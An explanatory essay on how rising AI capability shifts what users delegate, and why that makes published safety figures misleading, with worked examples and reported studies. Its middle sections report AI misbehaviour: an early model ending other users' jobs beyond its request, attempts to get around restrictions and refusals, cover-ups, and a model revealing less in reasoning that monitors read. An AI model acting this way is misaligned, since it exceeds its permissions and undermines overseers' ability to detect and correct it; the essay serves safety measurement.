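# How rising AI capability changes what users ask, and what that does to safety evidence

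## What users ask for, and why safety figures depend on it

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish figures on how safe those models are. The figures come from testing models before release, monitoring real traffic, or counting what has gone wrong. All of them depend on what people ask a model to do. A model's usage mix, which engineers also call the deployment distribution, is the share of each kind of request in real use. Usage drift is a change in that mix over time, and capability-driven drift is the part that happens because models can do more. People give a stronger model jobs with higher stakes, where a failure could do more harm, and they allow it more autonomy, so it does more without a person approving or checking its steps. Capability-driven drift can make a true safety figure misleading within months.

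### A better-aligned model that carries more risk

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it was offering only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour follows its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released, by essentially every measure it had, but also judges that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

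Anthropic explained this by comparing models to mountain guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts of the mountain. Anthropic gave three reasons why the same holds for models. A more capable model can do more harm when it fails, especially if it is good at breaking into computer systems. It often reaches a goal by methods that an average user finds harder to follow, so users who check only casually catch less. And because it works well with more autonomy and wider access, users have a natural incentive to watch it less closely.

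Anthropic's own staff acted on that incentive by using Mythos Preview broadly, often with wider access and less human interaction than they had allowed earlier models. A few dozen significant incidents followed, and the worst surfaced only in this internal use. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and it took down all similar jobs that other users were running. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions, but even these were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore attributed the risk to greater capabilities and the new uses they allow, rather than to a decline in alignment.

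That argument works by elimination, so it depends on the tests detecting any greater tendency to recklessness. Anthropic also reported that its automated audits struggle to imitate long sessions on network-connected computers, where the incidents happened, so the tests could have missed such a tendency in those sessions. Checking this would require incident counts for both models on the same long jobs.

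*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) objects to the comparison itself because it makes the danger look like a bargain between an expert and a willing client. It says people are more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine and to some extent the plane. This is a fair point about consent, since the people harmed by a failure often did not choose the job. The mechanism still applies, though, because an airline may well schedule a more reliable aircraft on harder routes.

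Not every release repeats this pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, again rated alignment risk as very low but higher than for its predecessors. But that month Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in alignment tests, so in that case the later model did not bring better behaviour to weigh against harder use. Anthropic's launch announcements do consistently encourage customers to bring harder tasks. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advertised a lead over the company's other models that grows with the length and complexity of the task, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, presents the newest versions as built for the most daunting technical challenges. These claims are evidence of what a developer hopes customers will ask for, but finding out what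 they do ask for requires measurement.

### How the overall rate can rise while the model improves

The guide comparison becomes exact once one sorts requests into categories. The category rate is how often a model fails on one kind of request. The overall rate is the average of the category rates, with the usage mix supplying the weights:

**Overall rate = sum over all categories of (share of use × category rate)**

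In an invented example, an old model fails on 1 in 10,000 routine requests and 40 in 10,000 long autonomous tasks. A new model fails half as often on each. Because it is better at long tasks, people give it more of them.

| | Old model: share of use | Old model: failures per 10,000 | New model: share of use | New model: failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 95% | 1 | 75% | 0.5 |
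| Long autonomous tasks | 5% | 40 | 25% | 20 |
| All requests | 100% | 2.95 | 100% | 5.375 |

The old model fails 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95 times per 10,000 requests, and the new one fails 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.375 times. The new model fails half as often on each kind of request but 1.8 times as often overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Changing one thing at a time separates the two effects. If people had kept to the 95/5 mix, the new model would have failed 1.475 times per 10,000, half the old model's rate. If they had given the old model the 75/25 mix, it would have failed 10.75 times per 10,000. So the improvement in the model halves the failure rate, and the change in use multiplies it by about 3.6. The new model's overall rate exceeds the old one's once long autonomous tasks pass roughly 12.6% of use. To cancel the whole effect of the shift to 75/25, the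 developer would have had to cut the failure rate in both categories by about 73%.

The example depends on the fortyfold gap between the two categories' failure rates. If a model failed about equally often in every category, a change in the mix of requests couldn't move its overall rate much, and an analyst could ignore usage drift. The size of the effect therefore depends on how far the mix has moved and how much failure rates differ between categories, both of which can be measured.

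A rate of failure is also not yet an amount of harm. For that, one has to bring in how bad each failure is and how much people use the model:

**Expected harm = number of requests × sum over all categories of (share of use × category rate × average severity of a failure)**

Suppose a failure on a long autonomous task does ten times the harm of a failure on a routine request. Expected harm per request is then 2.4 times as high for the new model as for the old. If the number of requests also doubles, total expected harm is 4.8 times as high. In this calculation, the first of Anthropic's three reasons is a rise in severity, which would increase expected harm even if the mix of requests stayed the same.

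Companies' published safety arguments already depend on how much customers use models and what they use them for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the reasons, which are that outside use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative in nature. Both reasons are about users, so if customers began to run the models as Anthropic's own staff do, the claim would lose much of its support even if the models stayed the same.

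### Three kinds of evidence, each tied to a pattern of use

A fixed safety evaluation gives every model the same tasks. The people who build it choose the mix of tasks, and they usually weight it toward hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for what was then the company's most capable broadly available model, includes benchmarks of difficult conversations based on real traffic. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warned that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. In another of OpenAI's tests, each run begins just after the model has hit a barrier, such as a message denying it access. The older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, and Astra did so in 19%. These are category rates for one situation. To estimate a rate in real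 use, one also needs to know how often people's tasks lead a model to such a barrier.

Abuse monitoring is the review of real traffic for harmful use, both by software and by people. It depends on the usage mix because monitoring has to separate harmful requests from whatever is ordinary. For cyber misuse of Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted requests into three groups by how common innocent use is. Innocent requests for computer worms should be very rare. Developing exploits, which are ways of using a software flaw to attack a system, has some innocent uses, and searching for vulnerabilities has many. That ordering is an estimate of the usage mix, and it can go out of date. Headline figures depend on the mix too. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, it reported that the model's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If more security engineers signed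 up, that percentage would probably rise, even with no misuse and no change to the safeguards.

An incident rate is the number of detected incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. Analysts measure exposure in conversations, tasks or some other unit, and the choice affects the rate. In internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs). It found clear cover-ups of wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. The two figures can't be compared directly because a transcript can contain many completions.

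Anthropic tied both numbers to their setting. It stated the first for the internal traffic it monitors, and it warned that cover-ups may be more frequent where the opportunity for one is more obvious. It also reported that attempts to get around restrictions were most common in jobs for which staff had not given the model the access it needed, and in jobs that an outage or a bug had blocked. An organisation that habitually gives its agents too few permissions would therefore see a higher incident rate than Anthropic did with the same model.

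### Four things that can move a safety figure

A safety figure can change from one model to the next because of any of four things: the model itself, the usage mix (as in the example above), supervision, or detection. Supervision is how closely people or other safeguards check the work and whether they can stop it. Detection is how many of the failures anyone finds.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the Mythos Preview system card, uses a similar division. It treats the likelihood of serious harm as depending on what models can do and how people use them, as well as on how prone the models are to the behaviour in question and how well the company monitors and oversees them. Anthropic would consider the harm very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people always reviewed what they produced. If models routinely ran important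 technical work with very little human oversight, it would rate the likelihood higher. The company reasons that harm requires both an attempt and a success, so it estimates separately how likely the model is to try something harmful and how likely the attempt is to get past the safeguards. It concluded that the risk from Mythos Preview is very low, but higher than for previous models.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how to isolate some of these causes. To see the effect of the model, the company simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour on the same tasks, so a change in what people asked for cannot explain the difference. OpenAI added that the result is mainly evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

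A different experiment shows the effect of supervision. Models worked in simulated offices with email, sales and project-management software. Without special instructions, Sol produced an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave the same models a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0% on the same tasks. A reader who compared Sol without the policy to Astra with it would credit the newer model with a gain that came partly from the policy.

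Detection is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the coding comparison from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the 53% fall could therefore come from misbehaviour that Astra's reasoning didn't reveal. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also did better in a test based on the models' actions. After an automatic reviewer had refused a risky command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

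A company that installs a better monitor will find more failures and stop more of them before they do damage. Its incident rate may therefore rise even as its expected harm falls.

Whether a change in supervision counts as a change in usage mix depends on how an analyst defines the categories. Suppose people keep asking for the same software fixes but stop approving each step. An analyst who separates supervised from unsupervised work will see the mix change. With a single "coding" category, the mix will appear steady while the failure rate within the category rises, as if the model had become worse. Categories for safety work should therefore record autonomy and stakes as well as subject.

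### Covariate shift and performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have studied both halves of this problem. They call one covariate shift, in which a system's inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then shown only cartoons. The equivalent for a safety figure is that people's requests change while the model's behaviour on any given request stays the same.

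Releasing a system can cause such a shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a cough test that developers release as a phone app. People cough into their phones' microphones, and the recordings no longer resemble the training data.

Performative prediction occurs when a model changes the reality it was meant to predict. The standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (2020), is a traffic forecast, which alters traffic because drivers act on it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a broader definition, a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment. This definition fits a coding assistant well, while the original fits only loosely because the assistant makes no such forecast. Once a company releases a model that can finish a day's work unaided, people start sending it day-long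 jobs, whereas requests to the previous model reflect what people thought was worth asking that model.

*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) combines the two ideas in a formula for covariate shift caused by the deployed model. Each kind of input gets an importance weight, which is its probability after deployment divided by its probability before. The average loss on the old data, weighted this way, equals the expected loss on the new data. In the invented example, the weight is 75/95, or about 0.79, for routine requests and 25/5, or 5, for long autonomous tasks. A developer who tested the new model on the old 95/5 mix would find 0.475 failures per 10,000 from routine requests and 1.0 from long tasks. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.375 and 5.0, which add up to 5.375, the model's failure rate per 10,000 in actual use.

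The calculation works only if the developer knows the new shares in advance and behaviour within each category stays the same. If "long autonomous tasks" used to be one-hour jobs and are now ten-hour jobs, the rate of 20 in 10,000 no longer applies, even if the share is right. The problem is worse for jobs that nobody gave the old model, because their old share is zero. Calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and no reweighting of past traffic can provide a failure rate for them.

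## Measuring what people ask for and how much they delegate

To reweight a failure rate for a new pattern of use, a developer has to know that pattern. A usage profile describes it by giving the usage mix over a stated period and measures of how hard the work is, what is at stake and how closely people supervise it. Whoever builds a profile chooses which features of a request to record, what to count, how to label it and which statistics to publish. Each choice can hide a real change in use or make one appear where none happened.

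### What to record

Safety work mostly requires measuring five dimensions of the tasks users give a model: difficulty, stakes, autonomy, domain (the subject or line of work) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo what the model did). None of them has a standard measure.

Anthropic has used several indirect measures of task difficulty. In a study of 100,000 conversations, Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long a person would need for each task, and the average was 1.4 hours. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead estimates what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The two measures can rank tasks differently, since an hour of specialist legal work may cost more than a day of data entry.

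Estimates of stakes vary even more with the definition. In a pilot that Anthropic ran with outside researchers, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. In a separate study, described below, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of Claude's actions to be irreversible. These findings can both be true because the Stanford group counted whole conversations, and its definition of "consequential" covered any work that affects other people or is hard to undo. A legal question meets that definition even if the model only writes an answer.

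The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays, and argues that developers can choose the level for a model of any given ability. Anthropic has measured autonomy by how long Claude works before it stops, by who makes the decisions, and by how much choice a task leaves to the model. In Claude Code, it found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. These measures can give different results for the same task. Building a website leaves many choices to the model even if a person checks every page, while deleting a thousand files from a list leaves almost none, even if nobody is watching. The deletion may well be more dangerous, so a profile should record whether a person approves and checks the work separately from how much choice the model has.

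The kinds of work people ask for vary by product. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions but 48.1% of those in Claude Code. If researchers moved from the chat window to Claude Code, data analysis's overall share could rise even if the mix within each product stayed the same.

Nobody can read millions of private conversations to assign these labels, so a model does it. With Anthropic's tool, Anthropic Insights, an analyst writes a question, such as what kind of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The tool then groups the answers, and the analyst sees only the categories and their shares. An earlier version, Clio, could also sort conversations into topics that nobody had thought of in advance. To prevent individuals from being identified,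 Anthropic leaves out groups with too few customers or actions, so the results will miss a dangerous new use that only a handful of customers have discovered.

### What to count

An analyst can count turns, tool calls, sessions or accounts. A turn is everything the model does from when it receives a person's message until it next stops. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or running a command. A session is the whole exchange, and an account is one user or customer.

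Suppose one programmer gives an agent a job that takes 200 tool calls, while 20 other people each ask for a restaurant booking that takes five. Coding is one job in 21, or just under 5%, but it accounts for 200 of the 300 tool calls, or 67%. If a new model does the same coding job more thoroughly and makes 400 calls, coding rises to 80% of calls, although nobody has asked for anything different. A more efficient model that needed only 100 calls would bring coding down to 50%.

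Counting sessions avoids that problem but can hide a change in supervision, because a session with one long unsupervised stretch counts the same as a session of short exchanges. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from outside Anthropic, measures agents' running time per turn but analyses supervision per session, partly because productivity data fit sessions better. Counting accounts better shows how widely a habit has spread, since a few heavy users can dominate either of the other counts.

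### Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It saw many more kinds of use on the API, but only one tool call at a time, because it has no reliable way to link a customer's requests into sessions.

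Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

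The median alone showed no change, partly because Claude Code was quickly gaining new users, who tend to give Claude less freedom. The long turns are few, but they matter a great deal for safety. A 45-minute turn gives a model 60 times as long to act before a person looks as a 45-second turn does, and Mythos Preview caused its worst incidents inside Anthropic during long sessions.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length can fall even when people delegate just as much unsupervised work as before. It fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic suggested that this was because the user base doubled between January and mid-February and because people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. If the new users all ran short turns, the number of very long turns would have stayed the same while their share of all turns halved, lowering the percentile. An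 analyst can guard against misreading such a fall by also publishing the number of turns that exceed a fixed length, such as 45 minutes.

A long turn also doesn't always mean more autonomy. A model finishes the same job sooner if it runs faster or divides the work among several agents running at once. Running time is also different from task difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compared this with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes and concluded that people allow models less latitude than the models can handle. But it warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time Claude ran.

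In the same study, more experienced users supervised Claude Code differently. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval, in which Claude Code acts without asking permission for each step. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when they see trouble.

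That is plausible, but the figures don't establish how much users are watching. An interruption suggests that a person was paying attention to that turn, but it is little evidence about the other 91%. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just come from people learning that they can change the setting.

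Claude's pauses are another check on its autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautioned that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

The company had Claude label 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of calls with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason may be that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

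These labels can err in both directions. When Anthropic checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Several of the riskiest groups of actions also appeared to be security tests, which would make real use look more dangerous than it is.

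A sample of tool calls overrepresents work that takes many calls, so the finding that software engineering makes up nearly 50% of them does not mean that half of all agents write software. Counting calls instead of jobs also makes irreversible actions look rarer. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs, but calculating it requires knowing which calls belong to the same job.

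### How use had changed by late 2026

Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, shows what a profile can miss if it covers only one product. In the January 2026 edition, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) put the share at 19% and found that the average conversation involved slightly lower-wage work than before. Meanwhile, coding was moving out of chat and into more automated workflows on the API, so the chat figures alone might make it seem that people were bringing Claude easier work.

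In the most recent edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. About a third of this gap came from people producing different things in Claude Code, and the rest came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of thing. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions more often run on the most capable models, which may partly explain the gap, but a difference of 0.26 points remained when both sides used the mid-sized model, Sonnet. A usage profile should therefore record the product as well as the model.

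Work done in Claude Code has also become more valuable. In Anthropic's sample of about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, the estimated price of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic considers these prices too coarse to take literally and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. The sample also excludes non-interactive sessions, in which no person takes part. Anthropic says these are a substantial share of activity, so the trend omits the least supervised work.

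Inside Anthropic, delegation has gone much further. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Agent hours first passed human hours in March, but that count also included agents that ran on their own, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). The August ratio covers only agents that employees directed, so it would have been even higher under the March definition.

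Agent hours may also include time spent waiting. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If the six agent hours include that waiting, only about 1.2 of them were work.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. The estimates are 12 hours for marketing staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research, which is more than twice the number of hours in a week. An engineer can take part in every session and still leave most of the output unread. "Human in the loop" is therefore a weak label by itself, and a profile should also record whether anyone checked the result.

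Some of the staff's effort has moved to managing agents, such as writing instructions for groups of agents or setting one to review another. This work rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported. A classification with no category for it would probably count it as coding and hide the change.

Anthropic's workforce is far from typical, and older evidence from elsewhere points to closer supervision. In its February study, Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people. It also cites Yang and colleagues, who analysed use of the AI search company Perplexity in 2025 and found mostly productivity and learning tasks.

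OpenAI publishes reports on how people use ChatGPT, but Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain both OpenAI and Anthropic release only the data they want others to see. The companies also choose their own categories and units, so outsiders cannot directly compare their percentages. Anthropic partly addressed these problems with a pilot in which outside researchers chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but the researchers saw only grouped results from one company's tool.

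### Comparing two usage profiles

The simplest comparison subtracts the old share of each category from the new one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines all the changes into a single number. It compares each profile with the average of the two. If p is a category's share in the first profile, q its share in the second, and m the average of p and q, then:

**Divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)**

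Each sum runs over all the categories, and a category with a share of zero in one profile adds nothing to that profile's sum. The result, in bits, is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no category in common. It stays finite when one of the shares is zero, so, unlike the importance weights in the previous section, it can handle a kind of job that nobody gave the old model.

The shares Anthropic published for Claude Code are a small worked example. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the three categories above it.

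| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 | Change in points | Contribution to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% | −14 | 0.014 |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% | +7 | 0.005 |
| Writing and data analysis | about 10% | about 20% | +10 | 0.012 |
| Everything else | 43% | 40% | −3 | under 0.001 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.031 |

For fixing broken code, m is 26%, so the contribution is ½ × 0.33 × log₂(0.33 ÷ 0.26) + ½ × 0.19 × log₂(0.19 ÷ 0.26), or 0.057 − 0.043 = 0.014. The total is only 0.031 bits on a scale that runs to 1, even though 17% of sessions would have to change category to turn the first profile into the second. The divergence also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Merging fixing and operating into one category would cut the divergence by more than half, to 0.015, for the same sessions.

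Random sampling produces some divergence even when the mix of requests hasn't changed. Two random samples of 1,000 sessions each, drawn from the same mix of four categories, will differ by about 0.001 bits on average. With 3,000 categories, roughly the number of work tasks that Anthropic finds on Claude.ai, keeping the average difference that low would take about a million conversations in each sample.

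What people ask also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. In the June Index, Anthropic found that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This weekly shift is a divergence of about 0.017 bits. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the Index each relied on a single seven-day sample. The March edition's sample ran from 5 to 12 February, so its differences from the previous edition could partly reflect the choice of week. Anthropic has since moved to continuous sampling, so analysts can compare whole months or the same season in different years.

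A divergence also doesn't measure harm. In the invented example in the previous section, the move from a 95/5 mix to a 75/25 mix produces a divergence of 0.061 bits, whatever the failure rates of the two kinds of request. A dangerous category could triple from 0.1% to 0.3% of use and add less than 0.0004 bits. The measure is useful for deciding when to look more closely, but analysts need to track rare, high-stakes categories separately.

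### Separating a new classifier from a new pattern of use

All of these comparisons depend on a label meaning the same thing in both periods, which it often doesn't. Suppose long autonomous tasks grow from 10% of use in October to 15% in April, and the company replaces its classifier in between. The old classifier catches 60% of these tasks and the new one catches 90%, while each mislabels 2% of all other requests as long autonomous tasks. The company would report 7.8% in October and 15.2% in April, a rise of 7.4 points when the true rise is 5.

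The remedy is to run the new classifier on the old traffic as well. Here it would find 10.8%, and the apparent change then splits into two parts:

**Apparent change = (new classifier on new traffic − new classifier on old traffic) + (new classifier on old traffic − old classifier on old traffic)**

The first part, 4.4 points, reflects the change in use, and the second, 3.0 points, reflects the change of classifier. The 4.4 is slightly too small because the new classifier makes mistakes. Dividing it by 0.88 recovers the full 5 points. The 0.88 is the share of true cases the classifier catches minus the share of other requests it wrongly includes. Estimating those shares requires comparing the classifier's labels with known correct labels for a sample of requests.

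A classifier's accuracy can change when the traffic changes, even if the classifier stays the same. In the pilot, Anthropic had outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations where they could check the answers. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. A question written for last year's short coding sessions could fail in the same way on this year's day-long ones. The error checks therefore need a fresh sample from each period.

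Estimates of difficulty are especially sensitive to which model makes them. Anthropic expects models to become better at judging how long tasks take, so the average task could seem to grow harder only because a newer model made the estimate. METR compared Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they correlated. This suggests that Claude ranks tasks reasonably well, but a model that overestimated every task by a quarter would produce the same correlation and a higher average.

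Automatic software logs are a more reliable check on a classifier's labels. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found logged code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier had marked as creating or modifying code. Logs also record turn length and auto-approval directly, so measuring them requires no classifier. There is no equivalent record for stakes, and Anthropic warns that some coding sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard either. For dimensions like this, the company has to run the old and new classifiers side by side before it retires the old one. It also has to do this while it still has the old conversations, which privacy rules may require it to delete.

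## Finding out how far capability causes the change

A usage profile can show that people have started giving models harder work, but not why. Better models may lead existing users to attempt more and may attract new kinds of users, including some who mean harm. They may also lead developers to give models more permissions in their products, and users to check the models' work less. But a price cut, an advertising campaign, the time of year, a new interface, or growing familiarity with a product could cause the same change.

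### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Existing users attempt more | The same people bring harder tasks once they have the new model |
| New kinds of user arrive | People who join after a release differ from earlier joiners from their first sessions |
| Products grant more permissions | Autonomy jumps when a default setting changes, and only in that product |
| People check less | Approvals and reviews fall for tasks of the same kind and difficulty |
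| Price | Use shifts when the price changes, mostly among customers who pay by the amount they use |
| Marketing | Sign-ups rise after a campaign, even one with no new model |
| Season | The change reverses, then returns at the same time next year |
| Interface | People using the same model behave differently in two products |
| Familiarity | Difficulty or delegation rises with the age of the account, whatever models come out |

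In practice the patterns overlap. A company often launches a model with publicity, new features and new prices on the same day, so a jump at release is weak evidence that capability alone caused the change.

If usage doesn't jump when a new model launches, that is weak evidence against capability causing the change. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code turns lengthened steadily, with no jumps at launches, which counts against an immediate effect. But people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, and this gradual learning would also produce a smooth curve.

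The effects of interface changes are hard to separate from those of capability. The extra delegation that Anthropic found in Claude Code persisted when the class of model was the same, so the product itself seems to matter. But a company has little reason to build a tool for long unattended jobs until it has a model that can do them, so subtracting the whole effect of the interface will probably remove some of the effect of capability too.

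### Sticky individuals in a changing population

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) provide the best evidence on whether individual users change their habits or the mix of users changes, in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. They studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the people they followed would be new. To track the population, they sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day. To track individuals, they took every conversation from 11,905 people, with about 250 people for each number of active days from one to 50 or more. A language model labelled the purpose of each conversation.

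Across the population, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. More complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. One possible explanation is that people were learning to ask for more.

Individuals barely changed, however. Hicke and Tomlinson split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Messages became 6–10% more complex, judged by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. People also asked for a narrower range of things. The corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large. Heavy users brought more complex and more professional work than light users, but they had done so from early on.

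The population changed mainly because new users behaved differently. Among people who were active for only one to four days, those who joined later already showed the newer pattern. Sampling could have produced some of the overall trend by itself, because nearly everyone in the April sample was new, while the September sample included heavy users who had joined in spring and stayed. Those heavy users would have raised the average even if each month's newcomers had been alike. Comparing only light users largely removes this problem.

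Later joiners may have differed because they were different kinds of people. Or they may have been similar people who formed their habits on a better product, while earlier users kept the habits they had. In the second case, capability would be changing the usage mix without changing any individual's habits.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, give some support to the idea that first habits last. They studied about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. People settled on ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, and the wording they used early on recurred 5 to 50 times more often than other wording. But users who switched to the newer GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again. Price and interface don't explain this well, because WildChat's operators offered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 free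 through identical interfaces. However, users chose when to switch, and more varied phrasing doesn't necessarily mean they were asking for help with harder tasks.

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their Copilot analysis on WildChat and again found that individuals usually changed much less than the population. Across the population, lookups fell in both datasets, but information gathering rose in Copilot and fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat. WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. The researchers could identify WildChat users only by IP address, so one "user" may be several people.

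Both analyses use conversations from September 2024 or earlier, when chatbots could do little work unattended. People who kept using Copilot for lookups had few long jobs they could hand over to it. They might change their habits much faster once a model could do a day of programming, so the threefold ratio may not hold for today's agents.

### Splitting a change between continuing and new users

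A company that can link sessions to accounts can run this kind of analysis on its own traffic. In an invented example, hard tasks rise from 10% to 16% of use. Continuing users go from 10% to 11%. New users, who supply half of the later traffic, are at 21%. The later average is therefore half of 11% plus half of 21%, or 16%, and the rise splits as follows:

**Total change = change among continuing users + new users' share of traffic × (new users' rate − continuing users' later rate)**

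This gives 1 + 0.5 × (21 − 11) = 6 points, with one point from continuing users changing and five from new users arriving. Arrivals explain most of the rise either way, but the exact split depends partly on a convention. If the analyst counts the continuing users' change only for the half of later traffic they supply, that change contributes 0.5 points and arrivals contribute 5.5.

The calculation assumes that nobody left. Suppose instead that half of the early traffic came from people who later quit, and that hard tasks were 8% of their use but 12% of everyone else's. The early average is still 10%, but among the people who stayed, the share of hard tasks fell from 12% to 11%. The analyst therefore has to compare continuing users' current use with their own earlier use, and count departures separately.

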